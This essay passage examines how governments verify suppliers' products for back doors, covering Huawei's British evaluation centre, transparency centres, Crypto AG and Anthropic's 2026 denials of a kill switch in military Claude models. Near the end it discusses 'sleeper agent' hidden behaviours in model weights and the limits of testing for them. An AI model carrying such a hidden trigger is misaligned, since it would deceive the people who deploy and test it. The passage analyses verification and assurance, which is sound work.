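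Location checks could reduce the supply of smuggled chips, which gives Beijing another reason to dislike them. A Chinese official could therefore want to discredit tracking even while sincerely believing that the H20 has no back door. American officials could mean it when they promise that they want only a chip's location, but they might be unable to bind their successors to that promise.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation center

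Britain handled a similar suspicion about Huawei by asking the company to open its products to inspection. Huawei equipment was already in the country's telephone networks when the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned the center, and the center's engineers worked within an annual budget agreed with the company. In return for access to the British market, Huawei let these engineers examine its source code and equipment.

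The government controlled much of the rest. Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products to examine. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the work, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy. The center had 38 employees at the end of 2018, including people who had accepted job offers, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). They evaluated 39 products that year.

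Huawei owned the center that examined its products, an obvious conflict of interest, so Ernst & Young, an accounting firm that GCHQ selected, audited the center's independence every year. The audits covered budgets, hiring and Huawei's cooperation but not the quality of the technical work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) shows how a supplier can hinder a review without openly refusing anything. Huawei missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces of hardware that the center requested in 2020, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine. The board found no harm to the center's effectiveness from the late deliveries, but it insisted that contracts must not constrain the NCSC's choice.

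### Matching the code to the equipment

Access to source code is useful only if the same code runs in the network. The engineers tried to confirm this by recompiling Huawei's code and comparing files, a test they called *binary equivalence*. The two files could differ in some bits, as long as the engineers could explain why.

This proved very difficult. By early 2019, after years of effort, Huawei had produced a repeatable version of one product, but no British operator could use it because it was incompatible with other parts of their networks. Three more products were being prepared or checked. The engineers traced the problem to how Huawei compiled its software. Its build computers still contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same input. Huawei also did not keep reliable records of which versions of its code and tools it used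 to build each product.

None of this means that Huawei showed the center false code, but the engineers could not rule that out. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the engineers could not be confident they had reviewed exactly the code that was running in British networks. The most useful lesson for anyone proposing a similar review of Nvidia's firmware is probably that a supplier can cooperate, hand over its source code and still be unable to demonstrate what it has shipped.

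Things improved in 2019, when the center matched eight product builds to their source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020). It matched eight more in 2020, and Huawei promised to make matching possible for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain from that December. But each match covered only one version, and Huawei maintained so many that the center had to examine five for the 5G base station alone, across four British operators. Huawei said the versions came from a worldwide product line, but the board had seen no evidence of this and so could not rely on reviews done in other countries.

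### What the engineers found

The center reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better searching and a few especially badly written components.

The engineers compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station to see whether Huawei was improving. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypted connections, in four different versions, plus 304 partial copies. The newer one had 6 complete copies, but it still seemed to contain 10 publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. In one part of the equipment that handled outside traffic, about 11 percent of direct calls to a common family of memory-copying functions used unsafe versions.

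Some of the code was misleading because developers had given an unsafe memory function the name of a safe one. A reviewer who searched for the unsafe name would miss it. The board suspected that the developers were trying to hide poor work that broke Huawei's own rules. Someone planting a back door could use the same trick, and a reviewer who saw only the code might not be able to tell whether it was meant to hide poor work or a back door.

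In 2019 the center found flaws in fixed-line network equipment that were serious enough for British operators to take extraordinary measures. It delayed giving Huawei the full details of one discovery that year so that Britain could protect itself first. Huawei repaired the fixed-line flaws but introduced another major problem in the process. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it reported, and as far as it knew, nobody had exploited those it described in 2020.

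That judgment fits the evidence, because a spy agency planting a back door would have little use for hundreds of ordinary mistakes spread across many products. But reviewers cannot tell from code why someone wrote it, and one of those mistakes could have been deliberate. The difference may not have mattered much to an attacker, since a Chinese intelligence service that knew of an accidental flaw could use it just as it would use a planted one.

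### Why the board offered only "limited assurance"

In 2017 the board was satisfied that the center provided assurance that risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated (HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017)). In 2018 it offered only limited assurance, and it did so again in 2019 and 2020. The board's conclusion changed because reviewers had learned more about the equipment, much of it bad, and not because the equipment had suddenly become worse. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* quotes the board's observation that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before.

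The phrase was a judgment about how well Britain could manage the risks over the long term. It did not mean that the equipment was probably free of back doors. The board could make this judgment only because the center's engineers understood the defects fairly well and, in an emergency, the NCSC could tell Huawei how to fix them. It did not have the same confidence in products the center had not examined. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software, but the board wanted to see evidence in the products before changing its mind. At the end of 2020, the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering.

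British operators also found that a known problem can take a long time to fix. Many circuit boards ran an old operating system that its maker would soon stop supporting. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected boards by the end of 2019, and a quarter still needed updating or replacing a year later.

### What became of the center

Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks because of US chip restrictions, not because it had found a back door. In May 2020 the United States tightened its restrictions on chips made for Huawei with American technology, which forced the company to redesign its products. The NCSC doubted that it could provide enough assurance about some of the redesigned equipment, and in July 2020 the government decided that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The center had already warned that substitute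 components would require it to analyze more hardware, which takes different skills from reading code.

American sanctions nearly stopped the reviewers' work as well. The center was part of Huawei UK, so the United States had put it on the same trade blacklist, and it had trouble buying testing equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a new company that Huawei still owned indirectly but that was not on the list.

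The 2021 report is the last one made public. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relays a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, decided to withhold the next one. The government has since ended the oversight committee's work and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The center was a separate body and may still be examining equipment, but outsiders have lost the reports that made the British arrangement unusually informative. Even while these reports were being published, some information was withheld. In 2019 a minister refused to tell Parliament which products the center had examined, on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament.

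### Reading source code on the seller's premises

Many companies offer governments a lighter form of review. Microsoft has let selected governments inspect its source code since 2003 and later opened transparency centers for these inspections in several countries. Huawei opened one in Brussels in 2019. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened its first in Zurich in 2018. Kaspersky lets visitors rebuild its software and compare the result with the released files, a test Huawei struggled to pass in Britain.

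Outside reviewers typically read the code on the seller's computers, may not copy it and sign an agreement that restricts what they can disclose. Sellers have good reasons for these conditions, since source code is valuable and a hostile reviewer could use it to find flaws to attack. Reuters reported in 2017 that Western companies including Cisco, IBM and SAP had let Russian authorities review source code in secure rooms, but that the American security company Symantec had stopped because it did not consider the reviewing laboratory independent enough of the Russian government.

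Reviewers can read only a small part of a large product's code in a short visit. If a product has 50 million lines of code and a careful reader gets through 200 lines an hour, five people working for two weeks would read about 80,000 lines, or 0.16 percent of the total. Software that scans the whole product can direct them to suspicious parts, and the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that the Banbury engineers could not have done their job without such tools. The seller decides whether visitors to a transparency center may bring their own tools.

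The British center also had permanent staff, who examined the same products year after year and reported their findings to the customers. A government that inspects code at a transparency center may be reluctant to announce that it found nothing, or forbidden to disclose anything it did find. The company can then advertise that governments have inspected its code, even though outsiders don't know how closely they looked.

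Offering this kind of access did not keep Kaspersky in the American market. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned sales of its software in the United States, concluding that nothing short of a ban would deal with the risk. It reasoned that Russia could compel the company to cooperate, and that antivirus software has extensive access to customers' computers and receives constant updates. The best argument for Beijing's suspicion of Nvidia is very similar, so a government that accepts the argument against Kaspersky can't easily dismiss China's as absurd.

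### Crypto AG and the customers who kept buying

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments, which used them to protect the messages of diplomats, soldiers and spies. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the full story in 2020, working from a classified CIA history.

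Ordinary eavesdroppers could not read the machines' messages, but American experts had arranged for many of the machines to use weakened encryption. One early electronic model seemed to produce an endless stream of random characters, but the stream repeated often enough for the National Security Agency to find the pattern. Some friendly governments received secure versions, so a customer who examined another country's machine might have found nothing wrong.

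Customers did become suspicious. Argentina concluded that its machines had exposed its communications during the Falklands War of 1982. A mathematician from the company went to Buenos Aires and assured officials that only an outdated voice scrambler was vulnerable, and Argentina kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing of the arrangement, and held him for nine months. Several countries canceled or suspended their contracts after he returned and spoke about it, but Iran resumed its purchases almost at once, according to the CIA history. The Baltimore Sun published detailed allegations in 1995, but the company went on trading for more than 20 years.

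The weakness could be found. Two Crypto AG employees who had not been told the secret broke the encryption of one model by comparing about 100 characters of coded text with the original message. They had the technical knowledge, the equipment and no reason to accept the company's reassurances. Many customers had the machines but lacked the expertise, and asked Crypto AG to explain how they worked.

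Decades of trouble-free use are therefore poor evidence against a back door used for eavesdropping, because eavesdropping causes no malfunction for the victim to notice. They would be somewhat better evidence against a faulty kill switch, which might go off by accident. The Crypto AG case also supports Beijing's suspicions. China and the Soviet Union never bought from the company because they suspected its ties to the West, and they were right, though they never had to prove it. But this is only one well-known case in which suspicion was justified. Nobody has counted the governments that, for the same reason, rejected equipment with no back door and paid more for something worse.

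### Anthropic's statements about its military models

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic had to defend itself after its own government designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic says its Claude models had been in use on US classified networks since June 2024. The company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) confirms that Anthropic received the designation letter on 4 March 2026 from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

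The government argued that Anthropic might interfere with military operations by controlling the models after delivery. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, denied this in a March court filing, stating that Anthropic could not switch the models off remotely or change their behavior. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in an April filing that it had no visibility into the deployed models and no kill switch, and that the Pentagon could test models before using them (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). Torre News' *Anthropic issues military AI 'kill switch' warning* quotes the filing as also denying any "back door".

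Some of these claims are easier to check than others, and the Pentagon can check the easier ones without relying on Anthropic's word. The classified network's operator can check whether Anthropic's employees have accounts on it and whether any connection leads out to the company. A model on an isolated network, like an isolated chip, can't receive a remote command. The operator can look for a timer by running a copy of the model on a separate machine with the clock set forward, and can use a checksum to confirm that nobody has replaced the files since they were tested.

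It is much harder to show that the weights contain no hidden behavior of the kind Anthropic trained into its "sleeper agent" models. Public accounts of the filings do not make clear whether the Pentagon's testers get the model's weights or only its answers, and neither side appears to have published test results.

The denial also does not settle the whole dispute. Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain requests, which may frustrate a commander even though the refusals are neither hidden nor remotely controlled, and it could decline to supply the next version. The isolation that makes its denial credible prevents it from seeing whether the military follows its rules. The filings deserve more weight than a press release because a false statement to a court can bring penalties, but they are still Anthropic's account of its own product.

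### The cases compared

| Case | Access given | Who chose the reviewers | What they found | What the evidence justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 in China | Materials that nobody has published; Chinese laboratories could also buy the chip | The Chinese government could have, but has named none | No published technical finding | A reason for caution, but no conclusion about whether the chip has a back door |
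| Huawei in Britain | Source code, equipment and years of contact with Huawei's engineers | The center hired them and the British government vetted them | Hundreds of vulnerabilities a year, which the NCSC did not attribute to the Chinese state | The products had serious defects, and Britain could manage the risk only to a limited extent |
| Transparency centers | Source code, on the seller's premises and terms | Usually the visiting government, with the seller's consent | Little that anyone has published | The visitors reported no problem in the parts they read |
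| Crypto AG | Working machines, with explanations from the seller | The customers | Suspicions, which the company often talked them out of | Long use did not justify trust |
| Anthropic's military models | Testing before deployment, according to Anthropic | The Pentagon | No published results | The operator can verify the lack of remote access, but tests can't exclude a hidden behavior |

Nobody appears to have set up a center like the British one to review AI chips. Forty specialists, at an assumed $250,000 a year each, would cost $10 million a year, or about $11 for each of the nearly 900,000 chips that the United States approved for Chinese companies. Access would be a bigger obstacle than cost. Nvidia would have to show its firmware, and ideally its chip designs, to people whom the Chinese government trusted, and sending such technology to China could require a US export license. A laboratory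 in a third country, with staff acceptable to both sides, might get around this if it reported only its findings and the fingerprints of the firmware it had reviewed. Nvidia would still have to produce firmware that others can rebuild, which took Huawei years.
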